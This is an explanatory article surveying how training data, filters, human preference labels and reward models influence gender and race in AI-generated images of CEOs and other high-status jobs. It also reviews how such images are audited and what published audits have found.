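# How labellers' biases shape AI-generated images of CEOs and other high-status jobs

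## How image generators learn from people's judgements

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The prompt "a photo of a CEO" is neutral, meaning that it names a job without specifying the person's gender, race or age. But the picture has to show somebody, and viewers will see that person as a man or a woman, light- or dark-skinned, thirty or sixty, so the generator has to fill in these details.

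When a prompt for a CEO doesn't specify gender or race, an image generator usually shows a man, and often a white man. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covers 36 papers on bias in these systems. Of the 32 that dealt with gender, 23 looked at occupations. The survey separates a generator's default (whom it shows for "a person") from its occupational associations (whom it shows for "a manager" or "a hairdresser").

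Bias in AI-generated images of CEOs and other people in high-status jobs may come from two main sources. One is the pictures the generator learned from. The other is labellers, the paid or volunteer people whose ratings, rankings and choices developers use to train or filter an AI system.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Developers start with an enormous collection of images, each with a caption. During training, software takes one image, mixes random noise into it, and gives the mixture and the caption to a neural network. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, write the mixture as

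$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $t$ runs from 0 (the image intact) to 1 (nothing but static). The network has to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction over all the images, at every level of noise.

To make a new picture, the software follows the path backwards. It starts with fresh static, the network predicts the direction, guided by the user's prompt, and the software takes a small step the opposite way. It repeats this until a clean picture remains, which takes 40 steps in Qwen-Image-2.0. Layout and overall content form while the static is still heavy and fine detail comes later, so the broad look of the person is probably fixed early.

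At this stage, training rewards the network for imitating its training pictures, not for matching any idea of what a CEO ought to look like. If nine in ten of the pictures with "CEO" in the caption showed men, a generator that imitated them perfectly would draw men about nine times in ten, and the random starting noise would determine which users got a woman. A generator trained only to imitate its images is a base model, and it can be heavily skewed before any labeller has compared two of its pictures.

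### Where the judgements come in

Even the captions contain some human judgement. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, learned from part of LAION-5B, a set of 5.86 billion image–text pairs. Its compilers took the text from alt text, the short description that a web page's author attaches to an image (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*). People who labelled a portrait "our CEO" influenced which faces the model associated with the job, even though they weren't rating anything.

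Machines now write many captions. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) used two vision-language models (systems that take in images and produce text) to describe each picture from its content alone. A picture of a woman at a desk doesn't show that she runs the company, so a system that works only from pixels must guess her job or leave it out. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes "knowledge captions" that add background information the image doesn't show.

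Developers also remove images from the training data, using filters (classifiers trained on people's judgements). The best-documented case involves CEOs. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company kept violent and sexual images out of the training data for its 2022 generator. Staff defined each category and collected a few hundred examples. Over several rounds, people then labelled images that were difficult for the classifier. OpenAI set the cut-off to catch nearly all the bad images, so the filters also removed many harmless ones, and the dataset shrank by about 5%. To check the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator with identical settings, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on all the data produced more men than women, while the copy trained on filtered data produced almost only men.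 The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

A filter built on human labels changed who appeared as a CEO, even though the labellers had judged only whether pictures were violent or sexual. OpenAI suggested that images of women in the data may be sexualised more often, in which case even a faultless filter would remove more women, or that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Only the second explanation would put any blame on the labelling, and OpenAI did not separate the two. It also attributed most of the skew in the model trained on unfiltered data to the data itself. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the company made the filters less selective for that version, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

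Another kind of filter uses an aesthetic predictor, a model trained on people's ratings to score how good an image looks, whatever the prompt. Taylor and colleagues studied one from LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B, that was trained on scores of 1 to 10. LAION ran it over the images with English captions and kept about 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5. A stricter cutoff of 6.5 left about 625,000. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected this way, so the preferences of a fairly small group of raters helped determine which images from the web were in its training data.

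Newer pipelines use the same idea with fewer human judges. Tencent's team for *WeLM-Image* (2026) cut 5 billion images to 0.6 billion with a series of quality and safety filters, and trained its aesthetic scorer on pairwise judgements from humans or other models. For *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a vision-language model scores the images, and those that pass its checks on text and prompt-following are kept only if they are in the top 70% for aesthetics. Human taste presumably still influences such a model through its training material, but indirectly, which makes it much harder to tell whose taste it is. The last round of ordinary training for Qwen-Image-2.0, about 10,000 steps after 950,000 earlier ones, still used images that the team had picked partly by hand for their looks.

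Once a generator can produce images, labellers can judge them directly, usually by comparing several images made from the same prompt and choosing the better one. These choices are called preference data. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected rankings of four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. Two labellers looking at the same pair agreed about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the judgements are noisy and reflect a lot of personal taste. Noise alone wouldn't make a generator favour men, because it cancels out over many pairs, but a bias shared by many labellers would remain.

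Some developers ask labellers for scores instead of choices. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu, Gao and colleagues tried both and found that ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 gave better pictures. They also commissioned a separate set of ratings for portraits, telling raters to focus on facial attractiveness and on realistic skin and hair, to capture "the standards of human beauty". Of all the labelling described here, these portrait ratings are the most direct way for raters' ideas about people to influence a generator. Many pictures of CEOs are portraits, so the ratings may affect them even though raters weren't asked about jobs.

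Image generators can also learn from the public's judgements. On the website Arena, visitors type a prompt, see two images from unnamed models and vote for one. Arena uses the votes to rank the models, but they can also be used for training. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. A generator tuned with a scorer trained on 10,000 pairs of images beat its untuned version in 54% of comparisons, and this rose to 64% when the scorer was trained on the full set. Developers therefore have a good reason to collect as many votes as they can, from anyone willing to vote.

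### What a reward model does with the choices

No company can ask a person about every image, so developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an image and gives the image a score. In most cases, the score predicts what labellers would choose. Training uses pairs of images from the preference data and adjusts the model so that the image the labeller chose gets the higher score. The adjustment is large if the model had the order badly wrong and small if it was already right. The usual rule for this is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the gap between two scores to the chance that a labeller will choose one image over the other. After enough pairs, the reward model can score images that no labeller has seen.

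The record of a labeller's choice doesn't include the reason for it. A labeller may have preferred one image of a CEO because the hands had the right number of fingers or because the man looked more like a boss, but either way the reward model learns only that the image was preferred. Because the reward model also takes the prompt as input, it can in principle score men higher for "CEO" and women higher for "nurse". LAION's aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so any such difference in its scores would have to come from clothes, setting and other visible details.

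*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways developers use reward models. One is to filter training data, as they do with aesthetic predictors.

Preference tuning changes the generator itself. In Ban and colleagues' version, the generator draws 24 images for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the images that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. With a neutral prompt, the 24 images can differ only in things the prompt left open, such as the lighting and who the person is. If men score slightly higher as CEOs, each round of training makes images of male CEOs slightly more likely, without anyone having intended it.

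Ban and colleagues add other rewards, including one for containing everything the prompt asked for, but that reward can't penalise either a man or a woman when the prompt specifies neither. They also saw a shared taste override explicit instructions. After tuning, their generator drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt requested a cartoon, and they had to build a detector to counter this. A neutral prompt lacks even an explicit instruction that might limit such a drift. However, they removed very short, vague prompts from the tuning set, so any effect on "a photo of a CEO" would have to carry over from longer descriptions.

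Developers can also use a reward model during generation, without changing the generator. In best-of-n, the software draws n images and keeps the one with the highest score; Xu, Liu and colleagues did this with 64. Noise optimisation starts from one sample of random noise and alters it step by step so that the resulting image scores higher. These methods make a bias easier to trace because the generator stays the same, so any change in who appears must come from the selection or the optimisation.

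Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, estimates that best-of-16, which generates 16 images and keeps the best, takes about 16 times as much computation as making one image with a tuned generator. At that rate, 1,000 hours of tuning on a graphics processor save more computation than they use after about 134,000 prompts, so a service with many users will normally prefer to tune. Bhatnagar also tested both generators on 398 prompts, with 128 tries at each. The tuned generator solved 20 prompts that the base model never did, and the base model solved 3 that the tuned one never did. Mostly, tuning had made rare successes frequent. The reward in that case was an automatic check on objects and positions, not anyone's taste, but if preference tuning works similarly, it would change how often a CEO prompt produces each kind of person the base model could already draw.

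Developers also use models of people's judgements to evaluate generators. Xu, Liu and colleagues ranked six generators by average ImageReward score, and the order exactly matched that of human judges. Results like this encourage developers to use the score in place of human judges. Problems arise when developers use similar judgements both to train a generator and to grade it. Ban and colleagues tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on data from Arena's voters, and the tuned version gained 69 points on Arena. The gain is good evidence that Arena's voters like the pictures, but if those voters also preferred male CEOs, a shift towards male CEOs would have helped the score.

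### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the outputs are skewed, so people who ask for a CEO mostly get men. The second is that labellers' preferences are biased, so when they compare equally good pictures of a male and a female CEO, they choose the man more often. The third is that these preferences cause part of the skew in the outputs.

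The first two claims can both be true while the causal claim is false. OpenAI's unfiltered copy produced mostly images of men, and no safety filter could have caused that. Labellers' biases might have too little effect to matter compared with sharpness and well-formed hands, or they might push the images in a different direction. Taylor and colleagues found that images were more likely to clear LAION's 6.5 cut-off if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men. Whatever the cause, that pattern wouldn't obviously lead to more images of male CEOs.

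A reward model can be biased even if its labellers were not. Abdel Magid and colleagues list several other sources of bias, including the generators that made the images for comparison, the prompts, and the design and training of the reward model. ImageReward, for example, started from a network already trained on images and captions, so it could have learned to associate men with management before it was trained on any rankings.

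The most direct evidence that labellers' biases affect how an image generator depicts high-status jobs would come from comparing the same generator's images before and after training on people's judgements, using the same neutral prompts and keeping everything else fixed.

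## How gender and race in generated images are measured

To tell whether training on people's judgements changes who appears as a CEO, researchers first have to count who appears. In this kind of count, called an audit, they usually choose some jobs, write neutral prompts, generate a batch of images for each prompt, label the people by perceived gender and race, and compare the totals with a baseline.

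### Prompts and images

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) picked 20 jobs, including CEO, surgeon, judge and scientist, and wrote five neutral prompts for each, such as "a photo of a CEO", "a headshot of a CEO" and "a person working as a CEO". Four versions of Stable Diffusion each made 20 images per prompt, or 100 per job, for a total of 8,000.

Studies need to test several wordings of a prompt because small changes can alter the result. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "an individual", "a human being", "one person" and "a person", and the gender balance differed markedly between these near-synonyms. Gupta and Brown measure this effect with a prompt sensitivity index, the standard deviation of the male percentage across the five wordings. Its average rose from 9.6 points in the oldest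 version to 13.3 in the newest. Much of this variation between wordings could be chance, because with 20 independent images per wording, five wordings with the same true male share of 85% would still have a standard deviation of about 8 points.

Some auditors also standardize the style of the picture. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, requested an ID-style portrait of one person with a neutral expression and a clean background. This makes faces easier to classify, but it also removes the office setting, which may affect whom the generator shows, and few people who want a picture of a CEO ask for this kind of portrait. Gupta and Brown kept the default settings, but many users add negative prompts (lists of things to avoid, such as "blurry"), which can also shift who appears.

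### Assigning gender and race

A few studies pay people to label the images, but most use software. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) describes three common kinds. Face classifiers, such as DeepFace and FairFace, use only the face. Models such as CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, compare the whole image with phrases like "a photo of a woman". Vision-language models answer a question about the person's gender.

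Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP differently, with the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits of real people who reported their own race and gender. CLIP turns each portrait into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers averaged the embeddings for each of eight groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White, female and male) to get eight anchors. They then assigned every generated image to the group with the closest anchor. This method defines each group by people's descriptions of themselves rather than by a labeller's guess.

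But closeness still depends on CLIP, which has job stereotypes. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) found that, on one set of images, CLIP scored male medical professionals 0.02 higher than female ones for the prompt "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A desk or a lab coat might therefore make CLIP more likely to classify a borderline face as "man". Several of the reward models that Abdel Magid and colleagues tested were also built from CLIP, so the measuring tool and the models could share some errors.

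Using several models to label images can reduce the effect of any single model's errors. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied generated videos and had three vision-language models label 16 frames from each. Labels were decided by majority vote, first within each model and then across the three. Three researchers also checked 400 of the videos. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for gender and 0.78 for ethnicity. The models' combined label matched the human majority for 99% of videos on gender and 83% on ethnicity. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the annotators were checking whether videos matched their prompts, not labelling them blind. Two of the three models also come from the same family (Qwen), so their mistakes may overlap.

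Other checks vary widely in quality. Gupta and Brown compared DeepFace's gender labels with one author's own on 50 images, and 48 matched. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used prompts for groups such as "three Black women" and took the prompt as the correct label for each of 1,832 faces. For *BiasIG* (2026), ten annotators labelled the main person in 1,000 generated images.

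| Tool | Test images | Gender correct | Race correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 50, one reviewer | 96% | not checked |
| DeepFace | 1,832 faces, label from prompt | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| FairFace | 1,832 faces, label from prompt | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| CLIP | 1,832 faces, label from prompt | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| CLIP | 1,000 images, ten annotators | 87.2% | 71.4% |
| InternVL (vision-language model) | 1,000 images, ten annotators | 100% | 74.3% |

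CLIP's accuracy on race is 95% in one test and 71% in the other, so a figure from one set of images may not hold for another. The test with 1,832 faces was probably easier. Its prompts named the race, which encourages a generator to draw someone whose race is easy to recognise, and the researchers left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which includes Latino as a fifth category, reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each group) of only 80.5% for FairFace.

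People also find racial categories hard to apply. Mucher and colleagues had two team members and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label 300 images by race. Agreement (kappa) was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between a person and Gemini, but it was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category. Most disagreements in that category were over whether someone was Hispanic or White. The measured share of "white men" among generated CEOs therefore depends partly on how a classifier separates those two groups, while the share of men is much more reliable.

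### From counts to scores

Suppose a generator makes 100 images of CEOs, and the classifier labels 85 as men and 15 as women. According to the US labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use, 31% of chief executives in 2023 were women.

Their stereotype score is the distance from an even split, |male % − 50|, which is 35 here on a scale from 0 to 50. Their amplification gap is the female share of the images minus the female share of the job, or 15 − 31 = −16 percentage points. A negative gap means that women make up a smaller share of the images than of the job. Cai and colleagues use a gender proportion score, (men − women) / total, which is (85 − 15) / 100 = 0.70. It runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men) and gives the same information as the stereotype score, plus the direction of the skew.

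Race needs measures that can handle more than two groups. One is the deviation from equal shares, $p_e - 1/k$, where $p_e$ is the share of images showing group $e$ and $k$ is the number of groups. Another is Simpson's diversity index,

$$1 - \sum_e p_e^2$$

which gives the chance that two randomly chosen images show people from different groups. If the 100 CEOs were 70 White, 12 East Asian, 8 Black, 5 Indian and 5 Latino, with nobody from two other groups, the White deviation would be 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56. The diversity index would be 0.48, against a maximum of 0.86 for seven groups. To compare races with census figures, Mucher and colleagues use total variation distance: half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

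Changing the number of groups in the baseline can make measured bias shift even when the images barely change. Cai and colleagues define seven groups, so no group's deviation from an equal share should fall below −0.143, yet many of their published values are near −0.20 or −0.25. Those values fit a baseline that counts only the groups each model produced, which was five for the video generator VideoCrafter-2 and four for the version tuned on human preferences. The implied White share was nearly the same before and after tuning, at 89.1% and 88.8%, although the published White deviation fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

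Two kinds of error affect all these scores. The first is sampling error. The 95% margin for a share $p$ among $n$ images is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Gupta and Brown quote 9.8 points for 100 images, which is the margin for an even split, the worst case. If 85 of 100 images show men, the margin is 7 points, so the true female share is probably between 8% and 22%, still well below 31%. If 17 of 20 images show men, the margin is 16 points and the range reaches almost to 31%. For the same 85% share, a margin of 3 points takes about 540 images.

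The second is classifier error, which extra images don't reduce. Following Teo and colleagues, if $p$ is the true share of men, and the classifier correctly labels a fraction $a_m$ of men and $a_w$ of women, the expected measured share is

$$\hat{p} = p\,a_m + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

If a classifier is right 96% of the time for both men and women, and it labels 85% of the images as men, the true share of men is 88%. The measured skew is too small because the images show far more men than women, so the classifier mislabels more men as women than women as men. If it instead recognises 99% of men but only 80% of women, the true share is 82% for the same measured 85%.

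Teo and colleagues hand-labelled thousands of generated faces to measure how large such errors can be. Even a classifier with about 97% accuracy misjudged a group's share by 4.98% of its true value, more than some of the fairness improvements reported in earlier papers. Using the classifier's accuracy to estimate the true share from the measured one cut the error to 0.62%. This correction depends on reliable accuracy figures, which can differ between real and generated faces.

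### Which baseline to use

The size of the skew depends on the baseline, and each of the three baselines used here has defenders. The 100 generated CEOs include 85 men, which is 35 more than parity and 16 more than men's share of the workforce would predict. If 90% of the training pictures labelled "CEO" showed men, the generator would be slightly less skewed than its data.

*INFELM* (2025), a framework for testing generators, acknowledges that official statistics could serve as the reference but assumes equal shares for each group, or parity. Cai and colleagues defend parity as a diagnostic tool. They argue that their prompts say only that "a person" is cooking or reading, so a strong lean towards one group must come from the model, whatever the real figures are. That argument is weaker for "a CEO", because the job title carries information about who is likely to hold it. A better argument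 for parity in images of CEOs is that pictures influence ideas about who can do a job. Mucher and colleagues endorse neither standard, but point out that 5% of US lawyers are Black and that even demographically accurate images can reinforce stereotypes and past exclusion.

Comparing generated images with workforce figures shows distortion beyond the inequality that already exists in a job. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. Using this baseline instead of parity can change whether a group counts as overrepresented or underrepresented. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the oldest version of Stable Diffusion showed women in 65 of 100 images of nurses. That is 15 more than parity but 22 fewer than the workforce baseline, because women are 87% of US nurses.

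Official job categories often fit prompts badly. Gupta and Brown matched "scientist" to a broad group that is 48% female, but women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. A generator that showed 20% women would have a gap of −28 points against the whole group and about zero against physicists. For "cleaner" they averaged janitors (29% female) with maids and housekeepers (89%). The official category for "CEO" includes the heads of both multinationals and small firms, but a generator may mostly draw the former. There is also no obvious reason why images from a generator used all over the world should match the US workforce.

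Comparing generated images with the training data is the best way to tell whether a generator exaggerates patterns in that data. Wan and colleagues describe a study by Seshadri and colleagues that did this for gender. The comparison requires access to the training images, which few companies provide.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) argues that any target is a value judgement, so auditors should declare theirs and measure against it. Testing labellers' influence by comparing images from before and after preference tuning can partly avoid the need to choose a target. If tuning moved a generator from 60 male CEOs in 100 to 69, the images would move away from parity but match the workforce exactly. People could disagree about whether that was an improvement, but the shift would be nine points whichever target they used.

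### What the labels miss

Only 6 of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed went beyond two genders. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) argues that labelling generated people can be a valid way to measure perceived gender, since there is no real person to misgender. But labelling still reinforces the idea that gender is binary and visible, and it can't capture bias against transgender and nonbinary people. Dong and Wang recommend reporting only totals, and averaging the classifier's raw scores instead of forcing each image into a category. An androgynous CEO with a score of 0.55 would then count as 0.55 of a man instead of a whole one. This helps only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 55% of faces with that score look like men to viewers.

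Errors can also depend on skin tone. Gupta and Brown cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face-analysis systems were substantially less accurate for darker-skinned women. If a classifier mistakes some of these women for men, an audit that uses it will undercount women, especially in sets of images with many dark-skinned people.

Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but lighting affects the result. Mucher and colleagues calculate the average lightness of the skin pixels on a scale from 0 to 100 and acknowledge that shadows can distort it. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried measuring skin tone but dropped it because the estimates were too sensitive to lighting and ignored features such as hair texture.

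Classifier errors are unlikely to account for a large skew. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of generated faces, concluded that classifier mistakes would have to line up across gender, age and race to explain all of the disparities it found. Small differences are less reliable, including those between images made before and after a generator's preference tuning. A constant classifier error would mostly cancel out, but tuning can also change lighting, make-up and photographic style, which may change the error.

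## What released image generators show for CEOs and other high-status jobs

Most audits have found that released image generators show mainly men in high-status jobs, often by a wider margin than in the real workforce. The main exceptions are some newer generators that have shown women in at least half of their images of CEOs, though only in small tests.

### Early audits

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment with filtered training data, described earlier, the prompt "a ceo" produced almost only men. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face (a company that hosts open AI models), then built a public tool for comparing Stable Diffusion's images of different kinds of worker. Gizmodo reported that "ambitious CEO" produced men in black and blue suits, and that every engineer was also a man. Luccioni also led *Stable Bias* (2023), which covered about 150 occupations. According to Gupta and Brown, it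 found that men and white people dominated the images from Stable Diffusion and the other generators it tested.

Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with US labour statistics. In some cases, the generator exaggerated existing inequalities almost completely, according to Tech Policy Press's *Researchers Find Stable Diffusion Amplifies Stereotypes*.

In a 2023 analysis of Stable Diffusion, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Bloomberg reporters recorded the perceived gender of the person in each image and counted almost three times as many men as women. Lighter-skinned men were the majority in every high-paying job, including CEO, judge, lawyer and politician. Only 7% of the images of doctors showed women, who make up 39% of US doctors, according to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026).

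In 2024, Wu and colleagues cited studies of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, minDALL-E and Karlo that all found more men than women in images of people across professions. A few jobs, such as singer and author, didn't follow the pattern.

### Stable Diffusion over four versions

Gupta and Brown audited four versions of Stable Diffusion and found that men appeared in 76.4% of their 8,000 images. The share was 77.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% for version 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. SDXL, which is one of the most widely used, was the most skewed, even though it was newer than versions 1.5 and 2.1.

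The gender balance in images of prestigious jobs barely improved after SDXL. In ten traditionally female jobs, such as nurse and librarian, the share of men fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In the ten traditionally male jobs, which include CEO, surgeon and judge, Gupta and Brown's totals imply a fall from 96.5% to 95.0%, which could be chance. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the four versions, was the most balanced overall, but for traditionally male jobs it was no better than the oldest, in which the share of men was between 93% and 94%.

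Averaged over the four versions of Stable Diffusion, at least about 92% of the images of CEOs, surgeons and judges must have shown men. This lower bound comes from the total for all ten traditionally male jobs and the figures for the others, and it assumes that every mechanic was a man. In the US workforce, women are 31% of chief executives, 22% of surgeons and 34% of judges. No version showed a higher share of women than the workforce has in any job except mechanic and pilot. The gap was especially large for scientists, with women in 1–18% of the images and 48% of the jobs.

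Race followed a less regular pattern, and a job's prestige didn't reliably predict how white its workers looked in these images. DeepFace, the classifier that Gupta and Brown used, labelled 59.1% of the people as white, and the share rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest. Judges had the highest white share, at 68.8%. But traditionally male jobs as a whole had a lower share than traditionally female ones (56.3% against 62.0%), mainly because DeepFace labelled more of the engineers, programmers and scientists as Asian.

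*BiasIG* audited eight open generators, including SDXL, and found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex, though race and age were badly skewed. This seems to conflict with the finding of 81% men in SDXL's images of workers. However, the two audits used different prompts and scores, and an average over many prompts can look balanced when some prompts produce mostly men and others mostly women.

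*BAFIS* (2026) tested Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with English and German prompts for 151 occupations. For all three models, more than 55% of the faces were male in both languages. When German prompts named the job directly, the figure was over 80% for Playground and Stable Diffusion. German job titles usually have a masculine default form, which may explain part of this.

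Even so, *BAFIS* found no exaggeration compared with German labour statistics. But Gupta and Brown found that the share of women in images from the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, was on average 20 percentage points lower than in the US workforce. The findings may differ mainly because the German statistics cover broad sectors that don't closely match the 151 occupations, and because the two audits used different lists of jobs.

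### CEOs in newer and commercial generators

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared five generators: OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4.0, xAI's Grok-2 and two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL Turbo (a faster version of SDXL). The researchers made ten images for each job with neutral prompts such as "A CEO in an office", and at least two people labelled every image.

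| Generator | Women among CEOs | White people among CEOs | Women among software engineers | Women among nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok-2 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

Ten images are too few for a precise estimate. If none of ten CEOs is a woman, the true share of women could still be as high as 31%, which is also women's share of US chief executives. If seven of ten are women, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The race figures also leave out anyone whom the labellers put in a group other than Asian, Black or white, so "100% white" doesn't rule out Latino or Middle Eastern CEOs.

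Imagen and FLUX generated roughly equal numbers of male and female CEOs, but no female software engineers and no male nurses. A balanced result for "CEO" is therefore poor evidence that a generator has stopped linking jobs to gender. CEO is also one of the best-known test prompts for bias, so developers may have paid it special attention. DALL·E 3 reversed the gender stereotypes, producing mostly female CEOs and mostly male nurses. Asian people appeared in 80% of its images of CEOs.

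Gupta and Brown also made 100 images with GPT-image-1, a later OpenAI model, but CEO was not among the five jobs tested. They report that 68.5% of these images showed men, compared with 84.5% for Stable Diffusion on the same jobs. The 68.5% is slightly off, because a share of 100 images has to be a whole number, and the results for the separate jobs average 70%. The biggest differences were for firefighters (70% men, compared with 94–100% in Stable Diffusion) and cleaners (65%, compared with 80–92%). All the construction workers in the GPT-image-1 images were men. These results are suggestive at best, because the test used only 20 images per job and one wording of the prompt.

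OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports the company's own measurements of the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", left the person's identity open.

| Images of individuals | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin tone | 90% | 59% |
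| Prompts that gave both genders in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |

The newer system was more diverse on every measure that OpenAI reported, but the difference was much larger for race than for gender. The last row shows how its images of women were spread across prompts. If every prompt had the same 21% chance of producing a woman, about 99% of prompts would have produced at least one man and one woman in 20 tries. Only 46% did, so the generator drew the same gender every time for most prompts and must have drawn most of its women for a limited set of them. The addendum doesn't give figures for separate jobs, so it is impossible to tell whether prompts for CEOs were in that set.

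OpenAI wrote at the time that it would use these measures to track its progress, but its later safety documents don't report them. Neither the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports who appears in response to neutral prompts. Both concentrate on harmful content, such as sexual or violent images, and on biological and cybersecurity risks. The contents page of the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers OpenAI's video generator, lists no section on bias.

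In an informal test of the first Sora with 250 prompts, WIRED found that it tended to show CEOs and professors as men, and flight attendants and childcare workers as women, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1000*. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company was studying changes to its training data and to users' prompts. OpenAI had acknowledged the problem in its document on Sora, but warned that "overcorrections can be equally harmful", according to the database's copy of the article. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, also ran an informal test, and its *AI Diversity Report* concludes that such biases have persisted as video generators have improved.

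### A CEO and an assistant in the same picture

Asking an image generator for two people in one picture can reveal stereotypes that pictures of one person don't show. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL·E 3 to draw one worker on the left and another on the right. They paired each of 20 stereotypically male jobs, including CEO, lawyer and physician, with each of 20 stereotypically female ones, in both left–right orders, for a total of 800 prompts. For comparison, they requested three pictures of each worker alone. Three crowd workers judged the gender of each person pictured.

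Two of the three images of a CEO alone showed a woman. When the CEO stood beside someone with a stereotypically female job, the CEO was a man in 28 of 40 images. The physician was a woman in all three solo portraits, but a man in 23 of the 40 paired images.

Three portraits are too few to show much about one job, so the reversal for CEOs would be weak evidence by itself, but the pooled result is much stronger. Men made up 35% of the people in stereotypically male jobs when DALL·E 3 drew them alone and 75% when it drew them in pairs. In stereotypically female jobs, the share of women hardly changed, from 75% alone to about 73% in pairs. DALL·E 3 therefore drew mostly women in single portraits for both kinds of job, and the contrast between male and female jobs appeared when both were in the same picture.

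Women made up 30% of the CEOs in the paired images. That is 20 points below parity but almost exactly women's share of CEOs in the US workforce, so whether the images count as biased depends on the baseline.

Wan and Chang always paired a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, so their test can't show how much of the change came from that contrast and how much came from adding a second person. OpenAI's figures for DALL·E 3 make it less likely that adding a second person caused the change. Prompts for groups, such as "three construction workers", produced a smaller share of men (61%) than prompts for individuals (86%).

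The stereotypically female jobs include accountants, editors and teachers as well as assistants and receptionists, so not all of them are junior. To isolate rank, Wan and Chang ran a second test in which both people worked in the same field, for example an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. One had a senior role (manager, supervisor, leader or CEO) and the other a junior role (assistant, employee, worker or intern). Across 216 images, about 60% of the senior people and 41% of the junior people were men.

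Rank therefore affected how often a person was drawn as a man even within the same field, though much less than the difference between jobs did. This 19-point gap is the most direct measurement here of whether generated images show men or women in charge. It comes only from DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, because the version of Stable Diffusion that Wan and Chang tried usually failed to draw the two people they asked for. The bias probably isn't unique to DALL·E 3, since *BiasIG* also found that the eight open generators it tested followed stereotypes in scenes with several people.

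### Age, dress and pose

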